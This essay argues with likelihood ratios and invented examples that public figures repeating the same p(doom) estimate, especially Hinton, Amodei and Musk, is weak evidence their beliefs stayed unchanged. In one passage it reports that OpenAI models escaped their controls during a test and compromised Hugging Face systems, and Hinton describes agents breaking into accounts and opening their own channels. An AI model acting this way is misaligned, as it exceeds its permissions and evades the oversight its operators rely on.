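# Why repeated public estimates of AI risk are weak evidence that beliefs stayed the same

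## Which AI risk numbers have been repeated, and what are they taken to show?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another outcome about as bad and as permanent. The term started as shorthand among people who discussed AI risk online, apparently in a 2009 forum comment. By autumn 2026 it was "suddenly mainstream", according to the columnist Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Many give their estimate without saying what period it covers.

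Many of the people who gave such a figure in or around 2023 still appear in the press in 2026 with the same figure or one close to it. The repeated number may not show that their views have stayed the same, though that is a natural conclusion to draw.

Prominent researchers began giving more public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page by the campaigners against superintelligence at If Anyone Builds It, collects several of these estimates. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, said about 20%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future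 within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most humans would die in that period. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, agreed with an interviewer's very wide range of 10% to 90%. It is harder to tell how much beliefs rose and how much more people simply started talking. Worry was already common in 2022, when 48% of 738 surveyed attendees of two machine-learning conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, reported the clearest rise, saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

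### Who has repeated what

Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk appear often in this coverage, and each has spoken a risk figure aloud more than once. Hinton is a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 with warnings about the technology, and Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Hinton's answers appear in If Anyone Builds It's collection, NDTV Profit and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Amodei's are in Fortune (2023) and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk's are in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* and Gigafact's timestamped transcript, *Elon Musk*.

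| Speaker | Occasion | Figure, and what it was for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | June 2024, question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models | More than 50% for the existential threat, on his own judgement; 10–20% all things considered | If Anyone Builds It (for the higher figure) |
| Hinton | September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
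| Hinton | September 2026, NDTV | 10–20% for catastrophic harm | NDTV Profit |
| Amodei | July 2023, interview | "maybe 10% or 20%" that this will go wrong | Fortune |
| Amodei | September 2025, Axios summit in Washington | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Musk | March 2024, Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20%" that AI ends humanity | TechRadar |
| Musk | October 2024, investment conference in Riyadh | 10–20% that "it goes bad" | The Spectator |
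| Musk | March 2025, interview with Senator Ted Cruz | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", for annihilation in five to ten years | The Spectator |
| Musk | 2025, X Takeover event | 80%, maybe 90%, likely to be "awesome"; about 10% for something like *Terminator* | Gigafact |

On these occasions, nobody gave the same figure in both 2023 and 2026. Musk's answers varied least of the three, but he gave all four in 2024 and 2025. Hinton gave 10–20% in June 2024 and again in September 2026, which is the closest example here to the pattern people have in mind.

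Amodei's estimate rose from "maybe 10% or 20%" in 2023 to 25% two years later. Measured from the middle of the 2023 range, 15%, the odds nearly doubled, although the earlier estimate was rough and "go wrong" is a milder phrase than "really, really badly". Press summaries make it look as if he keeps giving the same answer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his on-the-record estimate as 10–25% in June 2025. Three months later the same outlet wrote that he had given 25% in the past, and in September 2026 it again reported 10–25%. Some of this apparent consistency comes from recirculated numbers, which are old estimates quoted again without asking the speaker for a new one.

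Christiano would be an obvious fourth example, but his September 2026 statement gives no percentage to compare with his 46% from 2023. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on the "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers writes that Christiano "now" sees this risk, which hints at a change of view.

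Musk's and Hinton's estimates are also less independent than two separate entries suggest, because each man has explained his number by referring to the other's. At the Abundance Summit, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton. In a broadcast interview that Fortune covered, Hinton said it was unfortunate that he happened to agree with Musk on "sort of 10% to 20%", and added that this was a "wild guess".

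### From the same number to the same belief

The argument is that if the number is the same, the belief is the same, and so the concern of 2023 has held up against later evidence. Published versions tend to leave one of these steps for the reader to fill in.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* is a fair example from September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Axios answered that "his position has been echoed for years by AI's most influential figures", and cited Hinton's 10–20%, Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25% as evidence.

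This is a decent argument for Axios's purpose. Old quotations are enough to show that well-known people were saying such things long before the listing, so Hubinger didn't invent the worry to sell shares. The quotations are much weaker evidence of what the three men believed in September 2026. Axios says that Amodei's figure was a year old and gives no date for Musk's. It also observes that "the world underlying those p(doom) estimates has changed dramatically in just a year". If that is right, somebody ought to ask again about figures from before the change.

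A bolder version appears in an unsigned newsletter, JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026). It isn't a reliable source on the facts, but it lays out the reasoning unusually clearly. The writer claims that Amodei's estimate "hasn't changed much over time", and that this stability "might be the most unsettling thing about it", because he "does the math every morning before deciding to keep going". The newsletter gives no evidence that Amodei recalculates his estimate every day. The writer saw a steady number and assumed the daily re-examination that would make its steadiness impressive.

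The same newsletter makes the reverse mistake with Hinton, treating two estimates he held at once as a change of mind. In June 2024, he gave both a figure above 50% and the 10–20% range in a single session, in answer to two different questions about his opinion. The newsletter presents his 50% and his 10–20% as forecasts made eighteen months apart and attributes the drop to growing awareness of the danger.

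### Statement, belief and re-examination

The inference conflates what a person said, what they believe, and whether they have reconsidered that belief in light of new evidence.

In this report, a person's stated estimate is the figure they give in public. It is a fact about what they said, so anyone can easily check it if a recording or transcript exists.

A useful definition of private belief is the probability a person would give if nothing depended on the answer and they had no earlier answer of their own in mind. Nobody can observe this directly. Hinton's 2024 session comes closer than most public statements, because he gave both a figure above 50% based on his own reasoning and a figure of 10–20% that took everything into account, including other people's disagreement. It is debatable which of these is his belief, and a person who respects informed colleagues may sensibly act on the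 lower one. But someone who had heard only "10 to 20 percent" would not have guessed the higher figure. Hinton's own reasoning could also have moved considerably in either direction since then without changing the range he gives to broadcasters.

Coxon makes a similar claim about other people. In the resignation post that International Business Times quotes, he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. The claim comes from one departing employee and includes no names or figures. If he is right, at least some executives' public estimates are lower than their private ones.

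Re-examination is the part of the inference that people most often take for granted. It means returning to the question with the new evidence, prepared to change the answer. Suppose a researcher said 15% in 2023 and says 15% again in 2026. She may have considered three years of new models and accidents, decided that some of it raised the risk and some lowered it, and arrived at the same number. She may not have thought about the question since 2023. Or she may now privately think 40%, or 5%, and say 15% because people know her by that figure. Her public answer is the same in every case. We can say that her concern survived the evidence only if she re-examined it. If she never thought about it again, her belief is the same, but she hasn't tested it against the evidence.

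Public estimates of AI risk are probably often repeated without being re-examined. A model produces a new probability when it is given new data, even if the modeller hasn't reconsidered the question. But Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reissued in 2026, argues that p(doom) figures have no validated model or method behind them, and that the estimates of 2026 are no more rigorous than those of 2024. Hinton told NDTV that his own figure of 10–20% was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. A gut feeling can be well informed, but it changes only when the person reconsiders it, and nothing external forces them to. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock addressed vague forecasting by tying each prediction to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, but this doesn't help much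 with predictions of human extinction.

Hinton's NDTV interview also shows how little can be learned from the number alone. That July, OpenAI's models had got round their controls during a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton talked about agents that break into other accounts and set up their own channel of communication, said that "we just reached that point", and argued that development should slow down. He had plainly taken in new evidence and thought it serious, yet he gave the same 10–20% range as in 2024. The interview fits two explanations. He may have expected agents like these all along, in which case their arrival gave him no reason to change his estimate. Or 10–20% may simply be what he says when people ask, and his reaction to the news shows up in his call for a slowdown instead.

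Occasionally a speaker mentions evidence that might have changed their estimate. In September 2026 the developer of the speech service 15.ai, who posts under the name 15, put p(doom) below 1%, wrote that it hadn't changed much, and mentioned a new AI proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A single post is weak evidence that the developer reconsidered carefully, but it does connect the unchanged number to a specific event.

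Asking people about the evidence works better. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* presents interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, asking whether the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and other setbacks had changed their views. They were "still deeply committed" to their cause. This supports the claim that their concern survived later evidence, because the interviewer raised that evidence with them, although many have careers in the field and were unlikely to abandon the cause in large numbers. Most also said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. A p(doom) figure alone would not have shown that their timelines had changed while their commitment had not.

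A public estimate could also stay the same, or appear to, for several other reasons, whether or not the speaker's belief changes. Speakers seldom specify the outcome, the deadline or the conditions, so they may give the same figure in answer to different questions. People may stick to a number because they have already said it in public, and public figures may lose credibility, money or allies if they change it. If an interviewer mentions the old figure, the speaker may give a new answer closer to it. Journalists may reprint an estimate from years ago as though the speaker had just given it. The people interviewers return to may differ from those they drop, and the people whose views have changed most may prefer to stop giving numbers. And someone who gives a range as wide as 10–20% could double their estimate from 10% to 20% and still give the same answer.

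## How much should a repeated number change our view of what someone believes?

The researcher who said 15% in both 2023 and 2026 would very likely have repeated the number if she still believed it, but she might also have been fairly likely to repeat it if she no longer did. The repeat is good evidence of what she believes only if the first probability is much higher than the second. People usually consider only the first, which makes the repeat seem convincing.

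The likelihood ratio compares them. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For a repeated number it is:

likelihood ratio = P(repeat if belief unchanged) ÷ P(repeat if belief changed)

How much a repeated number should change our view depends on how likely someone is to repeat it if her private belief has not changed since she first gave it, divided by how likely she is to repeat it if her belief has changed. If this ratio is 1, she is equally likely to repeat the number either way, and hearing it again should not change our view. The higher the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the repeat suggests that her belief is unchanged.

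The odds we should give after the interview are the odds we would have given before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% probability is odds of 1 and a 75% probability is odds of 3. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule as posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds. In simple cases, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio.

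### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, 200 public figures each give a p(doom) in 2023 and answer the same question again in 2026. The example leaves out anyone who declines to answer. Between the two answers, 100 of the speakers change their private belief and 100 don't, so the odds that a given speaker's belief stayed the same start even.

Of the 100 people whose belief is unchanged, 90 repeat their number. The other 10 give a different one, perhaps because they were speaking loosely one time.

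Of the 100 people whose belief has changed, 30 moved too little to alter a rounded figure, so they honestly repeat the old one. The other 70 now have a noticeably different number in mind. Half of them report it, while the other 35 feel some pressure to stay consistent and give the old number. In total, 65 of the 100 repeat their old number.

The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.38. Counting people gives the same result. Of the 155 people who repeat their number, 90 (58%) have an unchanged belief, compared with the 50% we would have estimated before anyone spoke.

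Without the pressure, all 70 people with a new number in mind say it, only 30 of the changed group repeat the old one, and the ratio rises to 3. A repeat now raises the probability that the speaker's belief stayed the same from 50% to 75%. The unchanged speakers behave as before, so the whole difference comes from what the changed group says.

| Share of the 70 who keep the old number under pressure | P(repeat if belief changed) | Likelihood ratio of a repeat | Probability of unchanged belief after a repeat, starting from 50% |
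|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| A quarter | 0.475 | 1.9 | 65% |
| Half | 0.65 | 1.38 | 58% |
| Three quarters | 0.825 | 1.09 | 52% |
| Six sevenths | 0.90 | 1.0 | 50% |

Kass and Raftery reproduce a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which a ratio between 1 and 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention". Even the pressure-free ratio of 3 falls in that band. They call these categories a rough description, though. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, recalls the philosopher Ian Hacking's older objection that the same ratio need not stand for the same strength of evidence in every application. She agrees that this is a problem but thinks it can be solved. Given these doubts about the labels, the percentages are safer to use here.

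### How much depends on the made-up numbers?

A repeated number should change our view quite a lot. How much depends mostly on the share of people who keep giving a figure they no longer believe, which is also the hardest number to find out. Two sensible readers could put it at a quarter and at three quarters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* allows for such disagreement, since the rule for weighing evidence still holds for each person's own likelihoods. The readers will reach different conclusions, but they will know that they disagree about this share.

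If half of the people whose belief changed would still repeat their old number, for any reason, then people whose belief stayed the same are at most twice as likely to repeat theirs, because a probability can't exceed 1. A single repeat can therefore raise the probability that a belief stayed the same from 50% to at most 67%, however reliably people with unchanged beliefs repeat themselves.

"Belief changed" also covers both someone who went from 15% to 16% and someone who went from 15% to 80%. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post critical of using these ratios as an account of evidence, notes that Richard Royall, a leading advocate of the approach, generally restricts it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each outcome. Kass and Raftery handle broader hypotheses like "belief changed" by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible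 each one was beforehand. The 0.65 in the example is an average of this kind, and it changes if we count only big changes. Suppose "changed" means that the estimate at least doubled, and that a change this large always alters the rounded figure. Then people whose beliefs changed repeat the old number only because of pressure, half of them do so, and the ratio is 1.8. Even odds become 64%, which is higher than 58% but still far from conclusive.

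The starting odds also matter, and they needn't be even. Someone who thinks it 80% likely that a speaker's view is unchanged should go to about 85% after hearing a repeat with a ratio of 1.38. Someone who starts at 20%, thinking that three eventful years must have moved most informed people, should go to about 26%. After the same interview, they still disagree almost as much as before. When a commentator treats a steady number as strong evidence that a belief hasn't changed, much of their confidence may predate the interview.

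### Why a revision is better evidence than a repeat

In the same example, 45 people give a new number, of whom 35 have changed their belief and 10 have not. A new number is therefore 3.5 times as likely from someone whose belief changed (0.35 ÷ 0.1), and it raises the probability of change from 50% to 78%. A repeated number lowers that probability by only 8 points.

Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* why this asymmetry has to appear whenever repeats are common. If we could expect, on average, to become more confident after an interview, we ought to have been more confident already. So the expected movement up and the expected movement down must cancel. In the example, we expect a repeat 77.5% of the time, and it raises the probability of unchanged belief by about 8 points. We expect a new number 22.5% of the time, and it lowers that probability by about 28 points. Multiplying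 each chance by its shift gives a little over 6 points in both cases. We can predict most repeated p(doom) figures in advance, so they can't change our view much.

How strongly a revised number suggests a change of mind depends on how often people whose views haven't changed give a new number anyway. In the example, one in ten do. The rate is probably lower for a speaker who says "I used to say 10%, I now say 25%, and this is why", and if it were one in twenty, the ratio would be 7. It would be higher for a speaker who is careless with figures or gains something by appearing to have changed, so their revision would be weaker evidence.

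Amodei's rise to 25% falls somewhere between these. He gave a new number, but for a more severe outcome than in 2023, and someone whose view hadn't changed might give different numbers for the two outcomes. His answers are still probably better evidence that his view changed than Hinton's repeated 10–20% is evidence that Hinton's view stayed the same.

### Why five repeats are not five times the evidence

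If a speaker repeats the number in five interviews, we can multiply the ratios together only if each repetition is independent evidence. Five factors of 1.38 would then come to about 5.1, which would raise a 50% probability to 84% and be respectable evidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the repeats are independent once we fix whether the belief changed. In the example, this means that among the 100 people whose belief changed, someone who felt unable to say 40% in March would be as likely as the others to say it in June. But the pressure usually persists. If a researcher keeps saying 15% because people know her by that number, they will still know her by it in June.

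In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) applied the same mathematics to how much weight a layperson should give a second expert's agreement. He starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, learning that a hundred followers agree with him adds nothing. The same is true of a rumour you hear from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

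Goldman then shows that this holds even if the second expert doesn't automatically agree with the first. The combined ratio for two experts is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a second fraction: the probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that he agrees if the claim is false. If he is equally likely to agree in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the combined ratio is the same as the first expert's, whether he agrees 80% of the time or 40%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

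A speaker can be a non-discriminating reflector of her own earlier answer. She would repeat her number in the 2026 interview whether or not her belief had changed, just as the second expert would agree with the first whether or not the claim was true. If whatever made each of the 155 people in the example repeat their number once, whether honest belief, a small change or lasting pressure, makes them repeat it every time, then all 155 are still repeating it after five interviews, and 90 of them still have an unchanged belief. The probability that a speaker's belief is unchanged is therefore still 58%, the same as after the first repeat.

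In an intermediate case, pressure comes and goes, so that at each interview half of those still holding back give their new number, while the 30 small movers and the 90 steady believers keep repeating the old one. By the fifth interview, only about two of the original 70 are still giving the old figure. The probability of unchanged belief among those who repeat is then about 74%, just short of the 75% we got by removing the pressure altogether. More interviews can reduce the effect of temporary pressure, but the small movers will still repeat the old figure because rounding hides their changes.

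Musk's three answers of around 10–20% from March 2024 to March 2025 deserve little more weight than one of them, unless there is reason to think he worked out the number again each time. Hinton's answers to the BBC and NDTV came in the same month, so the second could add little evidence about whether his view had changed since 2024.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's opinion can deserve extra weight. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as an independent eyewitness does, or he can listen to the first expert's reasons, consider objections that the first never thought of, and still find the reasons sound. Similarly, a single speaker could re-examine her own view by estimating the risk again without looking at her old answer, or by testing her old reasons against what has happened since. Repeating the number doesn't show that she has done either.

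*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Either way, copied answers can still be evidence. A researcher who says 15% out of habit might keep saying it if her real estimate drifted to 25%, but be unable to if it reached 90%. Her later repeats would then count against a very large change, because people whose estimates had changed that much would tend to stop repeating the old number.

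A recirculated number is even weaker evidence than a habitual answer. The speaker's present belief has had almost no chance to affect it, so the ratio is close to 1. Readers may find it hard to allow for this. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which people took an opinion to be more widespread in a group when one member kept repeating it, even when they knew that it all came from one person. The experiments concerned how common an opinion is rather than whether its holder still believes it, but a reader who sees the same quotation in ten articles could easily make a similar mistake.

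### What the argument does not prove

A ratio of 1.38 is still above 1, so if all we know about someone is that she repeated her number, we should think it somewhat more likely than before that her belief is unchanged. The pressures on her to repeat it are not enough reason to conclude that she has probably changed her mind. The repeat would be evidence of change only if people whose beliefs had changed were more likely to repeat the old number than people whose beliefs had not. In the example, that would take enough pressure to keep more than six in seven of those with a new number in mind from stating it.

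The argument also gives no reason to expect a hidden rise rather than a hidden fall. In the example, the chance that belief changed is still 42% after one repeat. If increases and decreases were equally likely to begin with and equally hard to admit, each has a 21% chance. Claiming that a well-known figure is more worried than he lets on, or less, requires separate evidence.

A repeated number is even weaker evidence that a speaker re-examined her 2023 concern and kept it. Suppose that half of the 100 people whose beliefs stayed the same reconsidered the question, that the other half never thought about it again, and that both halves repeat their numbers equally often. After a repeat, the probability that a speaker reconsidered and kept her view rises from 25% to 29%.

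Someone might object that this makes persistent belief impossible to demonstrate, because a sceptic can attribute a changed number to a change of mind and an unchanged one to pressure. Yudkowsky's essay gives a grim example of such reasoning. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers took both fear and the lack of it as proof of a woman's guilt.

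The objection fails because the argument doesn't count both answers as evidence of change. A repeat raises the probability that the belief is unchanged from 50% to 58%, and a revision lowers it to 22%. A repeat can also be fairly strong evidence that a belief persisted, if the question makes it easy for people who have changed their minds to say so. If only a tenth of those people repeated their old number, while nine in ten of those with unchanged beliefs still did, a repeat would be nine times as likely from someone whose belief was unchanged. It would then raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

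A fairer version of the complaint is that a critic could assume a little pressure for speakers he believes and a lot for speakers he doesn't. The remedy is to choose a figure before looking at the answers and accept what follows from it. Someone who claims that pressure keeps half of the people who have changed their estimates from saying so also predicts that the other half will speak up. If a confidential survey found 70 people whose estimates had clearly moved, and 65 of them had also given the new figure in public, that claim would be wrong, and repeated numbers would be stronger evidence of unchanged beliefs than the example suggests.

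## Is the repeated number still an answer to the same question?

All 200 speakers in the invented example answered the same question in 2023 and 2026, but real interviewers seldom repeat a question word for word. A p(doom) is the probability of some event by some date, given some assumptions about what people do in the meantime. If any of these differs between two interviews, a speaker who gives the same number is making a different claim.

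Hinton has used roughly the same number for several different claims. In December 2024, the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported that he gave a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. The following April, Fortune quoted him giving a 10–20% chance of AI systems taking over, in the interview where he agreed with Musk. On stage in July 2025, he accepted a figure of about 20% over 20 years, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). His Newsnight answer of September 2026, quoted at length in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, was about all humans dying within a decade. In another interview that month, covered in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he gave 10–20% for catastrophic harm.

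| Date | Figure | Event | Period | Yearly risk, if constant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.35–0.74% | Irish Examiner |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given | Unknown | Fortune |
| July 2025 | About 20% | Catastrophe, then the death of everyone | 20 years | 1.11% | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | Death of all humans | 10 years | 1.05% | NDTV |
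| September 2026 | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | None given | Unknown | NDTV Profit |

### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

An AI takeover could leave people alive, so a takeover should be at least as likely as an extinction that follows from one. Someone who gives both the same number either thinks a takeover would almost always kill everyone or isn't distinguishing between them. In the July 2025 session, the event changed within a few lines while the number stayed at 20%. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked about "something catastrophic happening to humanity", and Hinton replied "More or less, yes". They were then discussing a 20% chance that AI "devours all of us", although many catastrophes would leave survivors.

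In 2023, Christiano put the chance of mass death at 20% and the chance of a ruined future at 46%, so the choice of outcome can change an estimate a lot. A researcher who started with those two estimates could become much more worried and raise her probability that most humans die to 46%. If an interviewer asked her in 2023 about a ruined future and in 2026 about mass death, she could honestly say 46% both times, although her probability of mass death had more than doubled.

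Some published estimates are for events other than doom. *If Anyone Builds It* includes an answer from Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who said "like 20 percent or something" in 2023 when an interviewer asked for the probability that she personally would die from AI before 2100. That probability includes cases where humanity survives, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills her and a million other people.

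### Ten years or thirty

The length of the period can change the claim just as much. If the risk is the same every year, and we call this yearly risk h, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. So:

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A 10% risk over 30 years means a constant yearly risk of about 0.35%. A 10% risk over 10 years means about 1.05% a year, which is three times as high. At that yearly risk, the September 2026 figure would be about 27% over 30 years, well above the top of the December 2024 range. But a reader who saw only the percentages would think that Hinton had chosen the lower end of his old range.

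The July 2025 figure could mislead readers in the opposite way, because a fall from 20% to 10% in fourteen months looks like a large drop in concern. At a constant yearly risk, the two answers are nearly the same, since 20% over 20 years is 1.11% a year.

These calculations may take the periods more seriously than Hinton did. The 30 years come from the newspaper's paraphrase of him, and the 20 years and the decade come from the interviewers' questions. In October 2026, Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) gave a vaguer period, describing his estimate as 10–20% for extinction "in the coming decades".

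Hinton's percentage has hardly moved, but by his own account his time window has become much shorter. He used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to iFeng's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article about the Newsnight interview.

It isn't clear what he expects to happen in that window. iFeng takes it to be the period in which AI might wipe people out. The Israeli site Srugim, in *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, takes it to be the time until AI systems become smarter than we are. Srugim's reading is probably right. In October 2026, the headline of Krone's *KI-Pionier*, an Austrian report on a lecture he gave in Vienna, put superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people) only ten years away. He had also revised a similar forecast before. In an older interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey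 Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he moved general-purpose AI from 20–50 years away to 20 or less. But he doesn't always use the shortest window. In a podcast that Gazzetta.gr's *Ο «Νονός της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης» προειδοποιεί* covered in July 2026, he said superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years, which is compatible with ten or less but sounds much less urgent.

If the window is for the arrival of superintelligence, a constant yearly risk is the wrong model, because most of the danger would come once such systems exist. A better one, assuming that a catastrophe would follow soon after their arrival if it came at all, is:

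risk by a date = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(catastrophe if superintelligence arrives)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone always puts the second probability at 15%. In 2024 she thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and is almost certain to arrive within thirty. Her risk is 4.5% for the next ten years and about 15% for the next thirty. By 2026 she thinks the chance of arrival within ten years is two-thirds. Her ten-year risk has more than doubled, to 10%, while her thirty-year risk is still about 15%. She could truthfully say that her p(doom) hadn't changed and still have good reason to be much more alarmed about the next ten years. Hinton's answers from 2024 and 2026 fit this pattern quite well, although he hasn't explained his reasoning this way.

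Some speakers give the risk for a period that begins when the technology arrives, not on the date of the interview. Christiano's estimate covered the ten years after powerful AI is built. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Someone who answers this way could come to expect AI decades sooner without having a reason to change the number. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, said 50% in 2024 for "an undefined time period", so we can't tell from that what risk he saw in any particular decade.

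### What does the estimate assume people will do?

Most catastrophes people worry about are ones that governments and companies might prevent, so a p(doom) depends both on how dangerous the technology is and on how well people respond. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't.

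An overall risk estimate can stay the same when changes in the beliefs behind it offset each other. Suppose a researcher thinks that the risk is 5% if governments respond seriously and 35% if they don't, and that there is a two-thirds chance of a serious response. Her overall estimate is 15%. Three years later, she puts the chance of a serious response at only a third. But safety research has gone better than she expected, so she has lowered the risk without a serious response from 35% to 20%. Her overall estimate is still 15%, even though she has changed her mind about both politics and the technology and would probably recommend different policies.

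Hinton has expressed changes of both kinds. In the July 2025 session he said that things were probably getting worse because regulation was coming much too slowly. Srugim reports that over the past year he has also proposed building AI systems that care about people, an idea that gives him a little more hope. We can't tell whether these changes roughly cancelled out in his estimate, or whether he ever worked out their effect on it.

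An estimate can also become conditional without anyone noticing. At a press event in Vienna in October 2026, reported in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, Hinton said that his figure also stood for the prospect that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing. He may have meant that 10–20% is the total risk across good and bad responses. But if he meant that the risk is 10–20% provided we do the right thing, his estimate of the total risk must be higher, since he presumably thinks that doing the wrong thing is more dangerous. For example, if the risk were 15% with a good response and 50% with a bad one, and the two responses were equally likely, the total risk would be 32.5%.

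### Hinton's own impression and his public range

Hinton's two answers to METR in June 2024, above 50% on his own judgement and 10–20% all things considered, can also change separately.

A simple way to combine one's own view with other people's is to take a weighted average:

public figure = weight × own impression + (1 − weight) × other people's average

Hinton hasn't said he uses a formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose his own impression is 55%, the people he respects average 5%, and he gives his own impression a weight of 20% and their average the rest. His public figure would be 15%. If his own impression then rose to 80%, the public figure would rise to only 20%, and if it fell to 30%, the public figure would be 10%. The more weight he gives to other people, the less we can learn from his public range about how he reads the evidence himself.

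Hinton's public figure could also change while his own impression stayed the same. If his colleagues' average estimate rose from 5% to 15%, the combined figure would be 23%. Journalists would report that Hinton had raised his estimate, even though the change came entirely from his colleagues' views.

It is hard to say which kind of estimate he gave in September 2026. On Newsnight he was commenting on Hubinger's figure of "over 10%", and he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Someone whose own impression was still above 50% could sincerely say all of this. We learn from his answer that he thinks the risk is well above 1%, but we learn much less about how high he thinks it might be.

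### Did Amodei repeat himself or raise his estimate?

In 2023, Amodei put the chance of this going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". His later estimate of 25% for things going "really, really badly" is above that range, so judging by the numbers alone, he raised his estimate.

The difference in wording doesn't explain the rise. If things go really badly, they have also gone wrong, so the worse outcome can't be more likely. Someone whose view hadn't changed should have given it the same number or a lower one. If Amodei meant both phrases literally, his estimate of the chance that things go wrong must have been at least 25% by 2025. But people don't choose their words that carefully in interviews, and "go wrong" may have been a casual way to describe the same disaster.

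The 25% he gave at the summit may be a repeat, since it is the top of the 10–25% range that Axios has attributed to him. If his best guess had been the middle of that range, 17.5%, the move to 25% would have raised the odds by more than half. If he had always leaned towards the top, he may only have dropped the lower end. None of these readings implies a fall, so a modest rise is a fair guess, but the wording can't rule out a repeat.

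The December 2024 report about Hinton has a similar problem. The Irish Examiner wrote that he had shortened the odds, because he had previously given a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But six months earlier, he had told METR 10–20%. Whether he seems to have become more worried or stayed the same depends on which older figure we use for comparison.

### How far can an estimate move without changing the answer?

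Even when the event, the period and the assumptions stay fixed, a rounded answer can stay the same while the belief behind it changes a lot. Someone could move from 11% to 19%, which multiplies the odds by 1.9, and still answer "10 to 20%". Single numbers are usually rounded too. Nearly all the public figures in this debate are multiples of five, and Christiano's 46% is a rare exception.

| Stated answer | Lowest and highest estimates it could cover | Change in the odds from lowest to highest |
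|---|---|---|
| "20%", rounded to the nearest ten | 15% to 25% | 1.9 times |
| "10–20%" | 10% to 20% | 2.25 times |
| "10%", rounded to the nearest ten | 5% to 15% | 3.4 times |
| "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" (Legg) | 5% to 50% | 19 times |
| "10–90%" (Leike) | 10% to 90% | 81 times |

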